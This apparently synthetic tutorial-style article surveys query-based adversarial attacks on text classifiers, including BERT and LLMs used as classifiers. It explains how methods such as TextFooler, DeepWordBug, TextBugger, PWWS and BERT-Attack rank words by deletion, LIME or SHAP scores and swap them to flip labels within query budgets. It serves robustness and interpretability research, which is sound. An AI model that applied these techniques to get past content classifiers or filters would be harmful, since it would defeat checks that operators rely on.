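# Finding the words that decide a language model's output with query-based attacks and explanation methods

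## How attacks and explanations both learn from queries

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of several topics for a news story. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and no one can tell from reading those parameters why a particular review was labeled positive. Researchers instead change a few words, send the altered text to the model and compare the new output with the old one.

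Query-based attacks and explanation methods both query a model to learn which words its prediction depends on. An attacker uses this information to search for a small change that makes the model give the wrong label. An explanation method uses it to give each word an attribution score, which measures how much that word contributed to one prediction.

### The victim model and its answers

The model under attack is called the victim model. It assigns each possible label a confidence between 0 and 1, with the confidences adding up to 1, and predicts the label with the highest confidence. Much of the research uses BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers train further for a single task such as sorting reviews. Large language models can do the same job when prompted for a label. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked LLaMA 2, Vicuna and GPT-4o as sentiment classifiers alongside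 BERT.

A query is one text sent to the victim model, together with the answer that comes back. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists query access as a capability of its own and gives the example of a model that a cloud provider rents out. What the attacker learns from each query depends on the level of access:

- With access to the internals (a "white-box" attack), the attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can calculate how the output responds to any part of the input. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case.
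- In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the confidence for each label and nothing of the internals. Some papers write "soft-label".
- In a label-only attack, the attacker sees just the predicted label. Most papers write "hard-label", and NIST writes "decision-based".

Some cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. For text, though, most of the debate is about whether the attacker sees confidence scores or only labels. Guo and colleagues say that most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) agree in *LimeAttack*, and add that providers usually limit the number of calls. NIST describes cloud services as returning either labels or confidences, so score-based attacks, which are easier than label-only ones, are not limited to the laboratory.

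Queries cost money, and a long run of nearly identical texts may reveal the attacker. Researchers therefore set a query budget, the number of texts the attacker may send for one attack. Guo and colleagues allow 50, 100 or 150 queries for film-review sentences that average 20 words, and 400, 700 or 1,000 for full IMDB reviews, which average 215. TextFooler, a score-based attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded against BERT on 14% of the sentences with 50 queries, 52% with 100 and 73% with 150.

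### What counts as success

Someone attacking an image classifier can shift every pixel by an amount no person would notice, but readers can see any word changed in a text. An attack on text is meaningful only if the altered text still deserves its original label, because anyone can get a model to label a positive review negative by rewriting it as a negative review.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sorted the requirements for adversarial examples into four kinds and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the requirement on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. Spelling the word "5umm3r's" changes too many characters, and "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but makes a reader suspect tampering. Which requirements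 matter depends on the use. A plagiarist trying to get past a checker needs correct grammar, while people who share an illegally copied document may not care that it looks altered.

Attacks often fail these requirements. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two well-known synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning. On a scale where 4 means "agree", TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits until people did agree, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. They also ran the two search procedures under equal limits, and GeneticAttack's succeeded more often. The published figures had suggested the reverse, but a good part of TextFooler's apparent lead came from accepting looser synonyms.

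The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts whose label the attack flips. Papers divide by different totals. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flips 60 of those 90. The success rate is 67% of the texts the model originally labeled correctly. The formula in Zhu and colleagues counts every text in the dataset that ends up with a wrong label, which gives 70% if the dataset still includes the ten texts the model mislabeled before the attack. Some papers also use after-attack accuracy, the share of texts the model still labels correctly, which is 30% here.

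Other measures describe the quality of the altered text. The perturbation rate is the share of words the attack changed, so one swap in a five-word sentence gives a rate of 20%. To measure semantic similarity, a separate program turns the original and altered texts into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is used to estimate how close the texts are in meaning. These two measures and the success rate are still standard. *OASIS* (2026), which compares label-only attacks under a fixed query budget, reports all three. Some papers add the number of grammatical errors or the perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the wording a low probability.

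None of these numbers establishes that the altered texts kept their true labels. Guo and colleagues checked this by having ten volunteers label texts altered by five label-only attacks. Their own attack did best, but the volunteers still gave the original sentiment to only 70.4% of its short reviews, compared with 90.6% of its long ones. Changing three words in a 20-word sentence leaves little context to preserve the meaning.

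### Scoring a word by deleting it

The simplest way to find out what a word does is to take it out. Let $p(x)$ be the model's confidence in the label it gave to text $x$. The deletion score of a word $w$ is

$$I(w) = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } w)$$

A large positive score means that deleting the word greatly lowered the model's confidence in the label, while a negative score means that deleting it raised the confidence, so the word had been evidence against the label. For a text of $d$ words, this takes $d + 1$ queries, one for the original and one for each deletion. Some versions replace the word with a mask instead of deleting it, so that the other words keep their positions.

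In an invented example, a sentiment classifier rates "Great acting saves dull plot" positive with a confidence of 0.80. An attacker, or someone who wants an explanation, then sends five versions of the text, each with a different word removed.

| Word removed | Confidence in "positive" | Deletion score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.58 | 0.22 | positive |
| saves | 0.62 | 0.18 | positive |
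| acting | 0.74 | 0.06 | positive |
| plot | 0.79 | 0.01 | positive |
| dull | 0.91 | −0.11 | positive |

"Great" and "saves" contribute most to the positive label, "plot" contributes almost nothing, and "dull" counts against it. Score-based attacks such as TextFooler rank words this way and then alter them in order, starting with the highest-ranked.

The method is weak because it tests each word with all the others still in place. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", deleting either word leaves the other to support the label, so both may score close to zero even though the prediction depends on the pair. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe this as a general failing of methods that remove one feature at a time, since each feature in a correlated group can appear unimportant even when the group matters a lot. Finding such groups requires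 removing several words at once.

### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME first creates altered texts by removing words in random combinations. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), it picks at random how many distinct words to remove, then picks which ones and removes every occurrence of each. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) specifies that each removed word is replaced with a marker for an unknown word.

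The victim model then supplies a confidence for each altered text, and LIME fits a linear formula to these answers by choosing the coefficients $b_0, \dots, b_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi_k \Big( p(x_k) - b_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} b_i z_{k,i} \Big)^2 + \Omega(b)$$

$N$ is the number of altered texts, and $x_k$ is the $k$-th of them. The variable $z_{k,i}$ is 1 if word $i$ is present in $x_k$ and 0 if it has been removed. The intercept $b_0$ is the formula's estimate for a text with every word removed, and the attribution score $b_i$ is the amount word $i$ adds to that estimate. The bracket is the difference between the model's output and the formula's estimate.

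The weight $\pi_k$ sets how much each gap counts. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to $\exp(-\text{dist}(x, x_k)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\text{dist}$ is the distance between the original and the altered text and $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls off, so texts that have lost most of their words count for little. The fitted formula only has to hold near the original, which is why LIME's full name, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, includes "local". The last term, $\Omega(b)$, penalizes complicated answers. In the original paper, it caps the number of words with a non-zero score, while the software uses ridge regression by default, which shrinks large coefficients.

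The user chooses how many altered texts to use. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one timing test. Someone running the model on their own laptop can easily make that many queries, but an attacker limited to 100 can't.

SHAP goes about the same problem with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features of an input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ words, let $S$ be a group of words that does not contain word $i$, and let $p(S)$ be the confidence when the model has only the words in $S$. (Lundberg and Lee define $p(S)$ as the output to be expected given those words; text applications usually approximate it by masking the rest.) The Shapley value of word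 $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\, \big[\, p(S \cup \{i\}) - p(S) \,\big]$$

The square bracket is the change in confidence when word $i$ is added to the group $S$. Here $|S|$ is the number of words in $S$, and an exclamation mark means a factorial, such as $4! = 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$. If we put the words back into a blank text in random order, the fraction is the chance that exactly the words in $S$ are already there when word $i$ is added, and $\phi_i$ is the average change in confidence from adding it.

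In the invented review, the other four words form 16 possible groups, so the Shapley value of "great" is a weighted average of 16 differences. The deletion score, 0.22, is the difference when all four other words are present, and it has a fifth of the weight. The difference between "great" alone and a blank text has another fifth. The other 14 differences share the remaining three fifths. In these, a partner word may be missing, which is how the method detects redundancy like that between "superb" and "brilliant".

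Shapley values also always add up to the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the blank one. If the model gave a blank text 0.50, the five values would sum to 0.30. Deletion scores don't have to add up to any particular total, and those in the table sum to 0.36.

The price is the number of queries. An exact answer needs every combination of words, $2^d$ texts in all. That is 32 for the five-word review and more than a million for a sentence of 20 words. In practice SHAP works from a sample, and Lundberg and Lee found a convenient way to do it. They proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values if one drops the penalty and replaces LIME's weights with

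$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}$$

where $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of different groups of that size. For five words, an altered text that keeps four words or only one gets a weight of 0.2, and a text that keeps two or three gets 0.067. For the full and the blank text the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match both exactly. LIME's own weights simply decline as more words disappear.

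Covert and colleagues added that the regression also returns the deletion score $I(w)$ if it gives weight only to the full text and the versions that lack one word. So the three methods are the same regression with different weights on the altered texts. They also share a problem. Most of the altered texts are fragments such as "saves plot", unlike anything in the model's training data, so some of what the scores measure may be the model's response to broken language. Since 2018, researchers have used attacks to test how faithful such scores are, that is, how well they match what the model relies on.

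*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. This method moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline (for text, word vectors made of zeros) to the real text, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part of the input along the way. The scores sum to the change in output between the baseline and the text. 20 to 300 calls are enough to compute them, but the method needs access to the model's internals, which an attacker who can only send queries doesn't have.

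In ordinary use, explaining an output takes little computation. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, a software library for explaining language models, put a typical attribution at 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient computations. For an attacker, the queries can take up much of the query limit. Before trying any synonyms, an attacker who deletes each word of an average IMDB review in turn uses 216 queries, more than half of the smallest limit that Guo and colleagues allow.

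### When only the label comes back

Suppose the service in the invented example returns only "positive" or "negative", switching at a confidence of 0.50. The attacker sends the same five texts. Their confidences are 0.58, 0.62, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.91, all above 0.50, so the service returns "positive" five times. With "positive" written as 1 and "negative" as 0, every deletion score is $1 - 1 = 0$. The attacker can no longer tell "great" from "plot" by their scores, and has learned from the five queries only that no single deletion flips the label.

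Zhu and colleagues report that deleting one word rarely changes the label, so label-only attacks can't use the ranking that makes score-based attacks efficient. Removing several words at once is more informative. If the effects of "great" and "saves" added up, deleting both would lower the confidence to $0.80 - 0.22 - 0.18 = 0.40$, and the label would turn negative. Such a flip is evidence about the two missing words, and enough flips and non-flips from random combinations can separate words that matter from words that do not. LIME already uses such combinations, and Ribeiro and colleagues allowed from the start for a plain yes-or-no model output. Label-only attacks from 2023 onwards build on this.

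### Describing a prediction and flipping it

An explanation succeeds if it accurately describes why the model answered as it did. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that told newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One of the deciding words was "Posting", part of the message header. It occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Without having to flip a label, they found that the classifier had learned a shortcut, a word that goes with a label in the training data without justifying it.

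An attacker instead needs a replacement that changes the label but keeps the meaning, and the scores don't measure the effect of replacements. In the invented review, "great" has the highest score, yet even deleting it leaves the confidence at 0.58, on the positive side. Replacing it with "terrible" might well flip the label, but it would also change the meaning, so the new label may be correct. "Excellent" would keep the meaning, but probably most of the confidence too. The attacker has to query the model again to find out whether another word with a similar meaning would flip the label.

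The texts that Morris and colleagues collected show that attacks often flip a model's label without preserving the text's meaning. To turn one review's label from positive to negative, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". In another review, it flipped the label by replacing "Great character interaction" with "Gargantuan character interaction", which would puzzle a reader. Their stricter version of the attack made a far less conspicuous change. It turned BERT's label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative to positive by changing "film" to "films". A reader would look for the verdict in "skip", which the attack did not change.

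## From 2016: ranking words by deleting them

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used deletion scores to explain models. They erased whole words, units inside a neural network and single dimensions of its word vectors, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Two years later, attackers began using almost the same calculation to choose which words to change.

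### Erasing words to explain a model

For whole words, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky measured the model's error on a text $e$ as $S(e) = -\log p(e)$, where $p(e)$ is the confidence in the correct label. The error is 0 at full confidence and grows as the confidence falls. The importance of a word $w$ is the relative increase in error when $w$ disappears, averaged over the set $E$ of test texts that contain it:

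$$\text{Imp}(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e \text{ without } w) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

(The formula in the paper has the two errors the other way round, but its results follow the sign used here.)

The score is an average, so it describes a word's role across a dataset, whereas an attacker needs to know its role in one text. Dividing by the original error also inflates the scores of words in texts where the model was nearly certain. If erasing a word lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.60, its score for that text is about 50. Erasing "great" from the invented review lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.58, which gives a score of 1.4.

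The researchers compared three recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, on sentences from film reviews. In the most accurate network, the highest-scoring words were "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). "Greatest" scored 9.5 in that network, 5.6 in the next best and 0.7 in the simplest, so the better networks depended more on words that express sentiment.

Some words had negative scores in particular sentences, meaning the model did better without them. Erasing "skip" from the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" cut the error by 83%, apparently because the network had learned to associate "skip" with bad reviews. "Bonehead" similarly raised the error in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used such words to diagnose errors. An attacker would leave them in, since they already push the model towards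 the wrong label.

The same paper also looked for the smallest group of words whose removal changes the model's decision. If $D$ is the group and $L$ is the label the model gives, the problem is

$$\min_{D} |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L(e \text{ without } D) \neq L(e)$$

An exact answer requires trying every combination of words, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second network to decide which words to remove. The network received a reward of $1/|D|$ if the label changed, where $|D|$ is the number of words removed, and 0 otherwise, with an adjustment that favored removing neighboring words together. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, where guests rate aspects such as service and location separately, the network mostly removed phrases about the aspect being rated. It had to remove more words to change the decisions of one sentiment model than those of another, and for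 the model that required more deletions, it sometimes removed remarks about other aspects too.

This is very close to an attacker's problem, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky noted the resemblance in a footnote, along with two differences. People make adversarial examples to expose a model's flaws and usually keep them similar to real inputs, while erasure is meant to explain a decision and removes words outright. Attackers also faced a practical obstacle, because the second network took the model's internal representation of each word as input. They adopted the simple deletion score instead, which doesn't need that access.

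### Misspelling the highest-ranked words

DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, ranks the words of a text and then misspells the ones at the top. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of scoring a word:

- The Replace-1 score is the fall in confidence when a marker for an unknown word takes the word's place.
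- The temporal head score compares the text up to and including the word with the text that stops just before it. For "saves" in the invented review, it compares "Great acting saves" with "Great acting".
- The temporal tail score does the same from the other end, comparing "saves dull plot" with "dull plot".
- The combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

DeepWordBug then swaps two letters in the word, or replaces, deletes or inserts one, as in changing "heart" to "herat". People can still read text with a few typing errors, but a word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and treats every string outside it as the same unknown word. For these models, the Replace-1 score therefore predicts the effect of a misspelling almost exactly, at least for the first word changed. It is less exact for attacks that use synonyms.

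Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30 character edits per text and tested the attack on eight datasets. Misspelling randomly chosen words reduced a word-level network's accuracy by an average of 7% of its original value. The reduction was 63% with the Replace-1 ranking and 68% with the tail score. Ranking by gradients, which requires access to the model's internals, reduced accuracy by only 16%. A character-level network has no unknown words in this sense, and its accuracy fell by 49% with the Replace-1 score and 11% with random choice. BERT splits rare words into smaller pieces, so misspelling a word doesn't simply erase it for BERT either.

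*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reduced the number of queries needed to rank words in long texts. It first sends each sentence to the victim model by itself, discards sentences whose label differs from that of the whole document, and sorts the rest by confidence. It then computes deletion scores one sentence at a time and stops as soon as the label flips. For a document of ten sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word takes 200 queries. If changing the first sentence is enough to flip the label, TextBugger needs ten queries for the sentences and 20 for the words of that sentence, plus those for testing changes.

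For each chosen word, TextBugger tries five edits and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. It can insert a space, drop a letter, swap two letters, substitute a similar-looking character such as "0" for "o", or replace the word with one that has a similar vector. The attack fails if the edited text's similarity to the original falls below a threshold.

Li, Ji and colleagues used TextBugger to attack ten sentiment services and models from outside providers. On IMDB reviews, TextBugger succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's services and 70% of the time against Google's. DeepWordBug succeeded 68% of the time against Amazon's, 56% against Microsoft's and 44% against Google's. Against Amazon's service, TextBugger changed 1.2% of the words. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the companies, which promised to fix them in the next version.

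### TextFooler step by step

Misspellings are easy to spot, and a spell checker can undo many of them. TextFooler, by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, uses correctly spelled replacements. It works as follows:

1. It calculates the deletion score of each word. If a deletion already flips the label, it adds the rise in the confidence of the new label, which moves such words up the ranking.
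2. It sorts the words by score and drops common function words such as "the" and "when", because changing them tends to ruin the grammar.
3. It takes the highest-ranked word and looks up as many as 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The vectors come from earlier work that adjusted them for finding synonyms.
4. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech.
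5. It puts each candidate into the text, uses a separate program to check that the sentence's meaning has stayed similar enough, and asks the victim model for its confidence scores.
6. If one or more candidates flip the label, it picks the one that keeps the meaning closest and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most, provided there is one, and moves to the next word in the ranking.

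In the invented review, TextFooler would start with "great". Suppose the best synonym, "terrific", lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.71. TextFooler keeps "terrific" and moves on to "saves". If replacing "saves" with "rescues" lowers the confidence to 0.48, the label flips and the attack ends with two of the five words changed.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries per text. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with a smaller share of the words changed (6.1%) but many more queries (1,134). Morris and colleagues showed that many of TextFooler's replacements change the meaning, so these figures overstate how often it finds a valid attack.

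### Scoring the replacement as well as the word

TextFooler's ranking ignores the replacements available for a word. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, which introduced the attack PWWS. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and tests all of them before fixing the order. Let $\Delta P_i$ be the fall in confidence from the best synonym of word $i$, and let $s_i$ be the word's saliency, the fall when an unknown-word marker replaces it. PWWS then ranks the words by

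$$H_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i$$

The fraction turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the best synonym for "great" lowers the confidence by 0.03 and the best one for "saves" lowers it by 0.12. If we use the deletion scores from the table as the saliencies, "great" has a weight of 0.23 and "saves" 0.22. Their final scores are 0.007 and 0.027, so PWWS changes "saves" first, while TextFooler would start with "great".

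The weights in this example are nearly equal, ranging from 0.17 for "dull" to 0.23 for "great". Saliencies are differences between confidences, so they are usually small, and the exponential function does little to spread small numbers apart. In practice, the order therefore depends mostly on the measured effect of the synonym. This means PWWS ranks promising replacements more than important words, and doing so requires testing every synonym of every word.

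*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the simple ranking but changed where the replacements come from. It scores words by masking them instead of deleting them, and considers only a fixed percentage of words, those with the highest scores. A second copy of BERT, trained to predict words from their context, then proposes substitutes for every position in a single run. The original word stays visible during this step, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the model could just as easily propose "dog". For sentiment tasks, it also filters out antonyms, which fit the same contexts as synonyms.

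BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per IMDB review, compared with TextFooler's 1,134, and reduced accuracy slightly further, to 11.4%. In one example, it replaced "highly" with "inordinately" in "I highly recommend it", and the victim model's label changed from positive to negative.

### Why ranking works, and when it fails

If the effects of separate deletions add up, working down the ranking finds the smallest group of words whose removal flips the label. With two labels, the margin is the distance between the model's confidence and the 0.50 at which the label changes. Removing a group of words lowers the confidence by the sum of their deletion scores, so the label flips when that sum exceeds the margin. The $k$ highest-scoring words have the largest sum of any $k$ words, so if removing them doesn't flip the label, removing any other $k$ words won't either.

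In the invented review, the confidence of 0.80 can fall by 0.30 before the label flips. Deleting "great" and "saves" together lowers it by 0.40. The only other words with positive scores are "acting" and "plot". Their scores add up to 0.25 with that of "saves" and 0.29 with that of "great", both less than 0.30. Every group of deletions that flips this label therefore includes both "great" and "saves".

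The argument also applies to replacing words with synonyms, but then the numbers to add are the drops in confidence from each word's most damaging permitted synonym. Ranking words by deletion scores is right only if the words whose deletion matters most also have the most damaging synonyms. PWWS directly measures the drop in confidence from synonym replacements.

Real effects often don't add up. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, asked what can be guaranteed under a weaker assumption. Let $f(S)$ be the highest output that an attacker can get for the wrong label by replacing only words in the group $S$. Adding words to $S$ can never reduce $f$, because the attacker may leave them unchanged. The function is submodular if the benefit of including another word $i$ shrinks, or at least does not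 grow, as the group gets larger:

$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } i \notin B$$

For such functions, a greedy search that always adds the word with the largest immediate benefit achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best group of the same size. Lei and colleagues also showed that finding the best group is NP-hard in general, so a quick method with a known worst case is valuable.

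An attack can meet the guarantee without flipping the label. Suppose the best two replacements would raise "negative" from 0.20 to 0.60 in the invented review. Sixty-three percent of that gain would raise it to only 0.45, so the label would stay positive.

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of simplified network, but neither proof covers BERT. The first is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to successive groups of words. The proof requires that the groups do not overlap, that the final weights are not negative, and that the attacker uses only replacements that do not lower any filter's response. It also leaves out the last step, which turns outputs into confidences. The second is a recurrent network that carries a single number from word to word, with positive weights and an activation function that rises more and more slowly.

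The guarantee also applies to a search that recalculates the benefits after every change. TextFooler ranks the words once and keeps that order, so the guarantee does not cover it even when the function is submodular.

Redundant words, such as "superb" and "brilliant" in the same review, violate the submodularity assumption. Removing either word has more effect once the other is gone, which submodularity rules out. Some later attacks rank words with LIME or SHAP, which can detect such pairs.

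### Does the order matter?

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's ranking by choosing words at random while keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT then kept 68.3% accuracy on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the ranked attack. On news topics the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. The changes lowered accuracy much more when the ranking chose the words. However, the random version had to stop after the same number of changes, so the test doesn't show whether it would have flipped the labels by changing more words.

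BERT-Attack compares three orders for attacking words on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attack cut accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, to 20.2% in random order and to 27.2% when it started with the least important. Starting with the least important words still flipped most labels, but it changed 15.0% of the words, compared with 8.8% when starting with the most important.

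The results of Ren and colleagues are less favorable to deletion-style rankings. They attacked a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, always using the best synonym for each word and varying only the order of replacement. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 9.6% when they followed saliency and to 10.0% when they went from the first word to the last. The share of words changed was also similar, at 14.4% and 15.1%. PWWS, which also considers the effect of each replacement, lowered accuracy to 5.5% while changing 3.8% of the words. In this test, knowing which replacements worked helped much more than knowing which words the model relied on.

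Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, made the broadest comparison. Like Morris and colleagues in their smaller test, they varied only the search and kept the rules for replacements the same. They ran the comparison across three sources of replacements, three datasets and two victim models. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements from word vectors and from HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

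| Search | Success, word vectors | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| PWWS | 35.3% | 259 | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Greedy, scored again after each change | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

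Beam search works like the greedy search but keeps the eight best altered texts at each step instead of one. Particle swarm optimization keeps 60 altered texts and recombines them over up to 20 rounds.

When replacements came from word vectors, the deletion ranking succeeded only 4 percentage points more often than random order and used three times as many queries. On short film reviews, random order did slightly better. With replacements from WordNet, the two were practically equal, at 54.3% and 53.9%. But with HowNet, the ranking succeeded 20 percentage points more often on Yelp. A possible explanation is that the rules limit how much the whole text may differ from the original, so an attack that makes many useless changes first can reach that limit before it changes the words that matter.

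These results are compatible with the large differences Jin and colleagues found. An attack that changes words in random order does badly when it may change only as many words as the ranked attack, and much better when it can continue. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a ranking has found the words that decided the original label, and the number of changes needed is better evidence.

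The greedy search that rescores after each change succeeded more often than the deletion ranking with both sources of replacements in the table, though it used four to ten times as many queries. It also changed fewer words (3.4% against 6.9% on Yelp with word vectors), and its success rate was close to that of beam search, which explores many more combinations. Yoo and colleagues took the similar success rates as a sign that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular after all. They still recommended ranking the words once for long texts or when time is limited, because the number of queries then grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than with its square as it does when rescoring.

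In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) questioned the benchmarks. They found that simple heuristics, which pick replacements from a word's nearest neighbors without consulting the victim model, had substantial success under strict rules and almost complete success without them. The heuristics needed about a tenth of the queries. Berger and colleagues concluded that the standard tasks were too easy and the rules on replacements too strict for meaningful research on such attacks. An attack that succeeds without information about the victim model doesn't show which words the model relies on.

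### Reducing the cost of ranking

Even a crude ranking saves many queries compared with testing every combination of replacements. A text of $W$ words with $T$ possible replacements each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For five words with ten replacements each, that is 161,050. Ranking the five words takes six queries, including one for the original text, and trying ten replacements for each word takes at most 50 more.

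As attacks became better at choosing replacements, ranking took up a larger share of the queries. Scoring the words in an average IMDB review, which has 215, takes about a fifth of TextFooler's 1,134 queries and nearly half of BERT-Attack's 454. On Yelp reviews with word vectors, attacks used 189 queries with deletion ranking and 61 with random order, and the ranking accounts for most of the difference. Yoo and colleagues found that random order does better than deletion ranking when the query budget is very small, because ranking uses up queries before the attack tries any replacements.

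Explain2Attack avoids querying the victim model to rank words by learning which words matter on another dataset. The attacker can then reserve queries to the victim model for testing replacements. How many queries this saves depends on how far the victim model relies on the same words.

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, still ranked words by querying the victim model but removed many words at a time. BinarySelect splits the text in two and removes each half in turn. It then splits the half whose removal lowers the model's confidence more, and repeats until one word is left. Finding the first relevant word among $n$ words takes $2 \log_2 n$ queries, or about 16 for a review of 215 words.

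If the effects of removing individual words from the invented review are additive, removing "great acting" lowers the confidence by 0.28 and removing "saves dull plot" lowers it by 0.08. BinarySelect continues with "great acting", tests its two words and returns "great" after four queries instead of five.

The method can miss the highest-scoring word when words that support the label and words that count against it fall in the same half. If "great" and "dull" were in the same half, removing both would lower the confidence by only 0.11, while removing the other three words would lower it by 0.25. The search would then continue among those three and return "saves".

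Ghosh and Rusert tested BinarySelect on three datasets and five classifiers. It cut the average number of queries by up to 60% but also reduced attack success, though by less. It uses confidence scores to choose between the halves, so it can't replace label-only attacks such as LimeAttack.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) proposes compromises between the two approaches. The search can split a text into any number of segments, $N$. With $N = 2$ it is the same as BinarySelect, and with one segment per word it is the ordinary deletion ranking. Hybrid Select splits long stretches into segments and switches to single words once a stretch is short enough. Dynamic Select uses past results to choose the method for each text length. Over four datasets and six victim models, the best version reduced the number of queries by up to 25.82% on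 average without making the attack less effective. BinarySelect's largest saving was more than twice as big, but it made the attack less successful.

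## From 2018: using attacks to test and build explanations

Attackers had taken the deletion score from explanation research, and from 2018 explanation researchers used attackers' search methods to check whether an explanation had found the words that a model relies on. Readers can't check this by judgment alone, because a model may rely on words that no reader would choose.

### Removing the words that seem unimportant

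*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes input reduction, which looks for large changes to the input that keep the label the same, whereas an attack looks for a small change that flips it. Input reduction removes the word with the lowest importance score, rescores the remaining words, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. If the scores are right, the words left at the end should be the ones that decided the prediction.

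The importance score is the deletion score, which the researchers estimated by multiplying each word's vector by the gradient of the confidence. This scores all words in one pass through the network, and it led to the same words being removed as when the scores came from actual deletions. To find the shortest possible remainder, the researchers added a beam search that kept up to five candidates.

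They tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about an image. They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in the second task, leaving an average of 2.3, 1.5 and 2.3 words respectively. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

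People struggled to understand these reduced texts. On paragraph questions that the model had answered correctly, crowd workers scored 80.6 out of 100 with the full question and 31.7 with the reduced one. On image questions, their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When workers compared a reduced text with one with the same number of words removed at random, they preferred the reduced text between 42% and 62% of the time, depending on the task.

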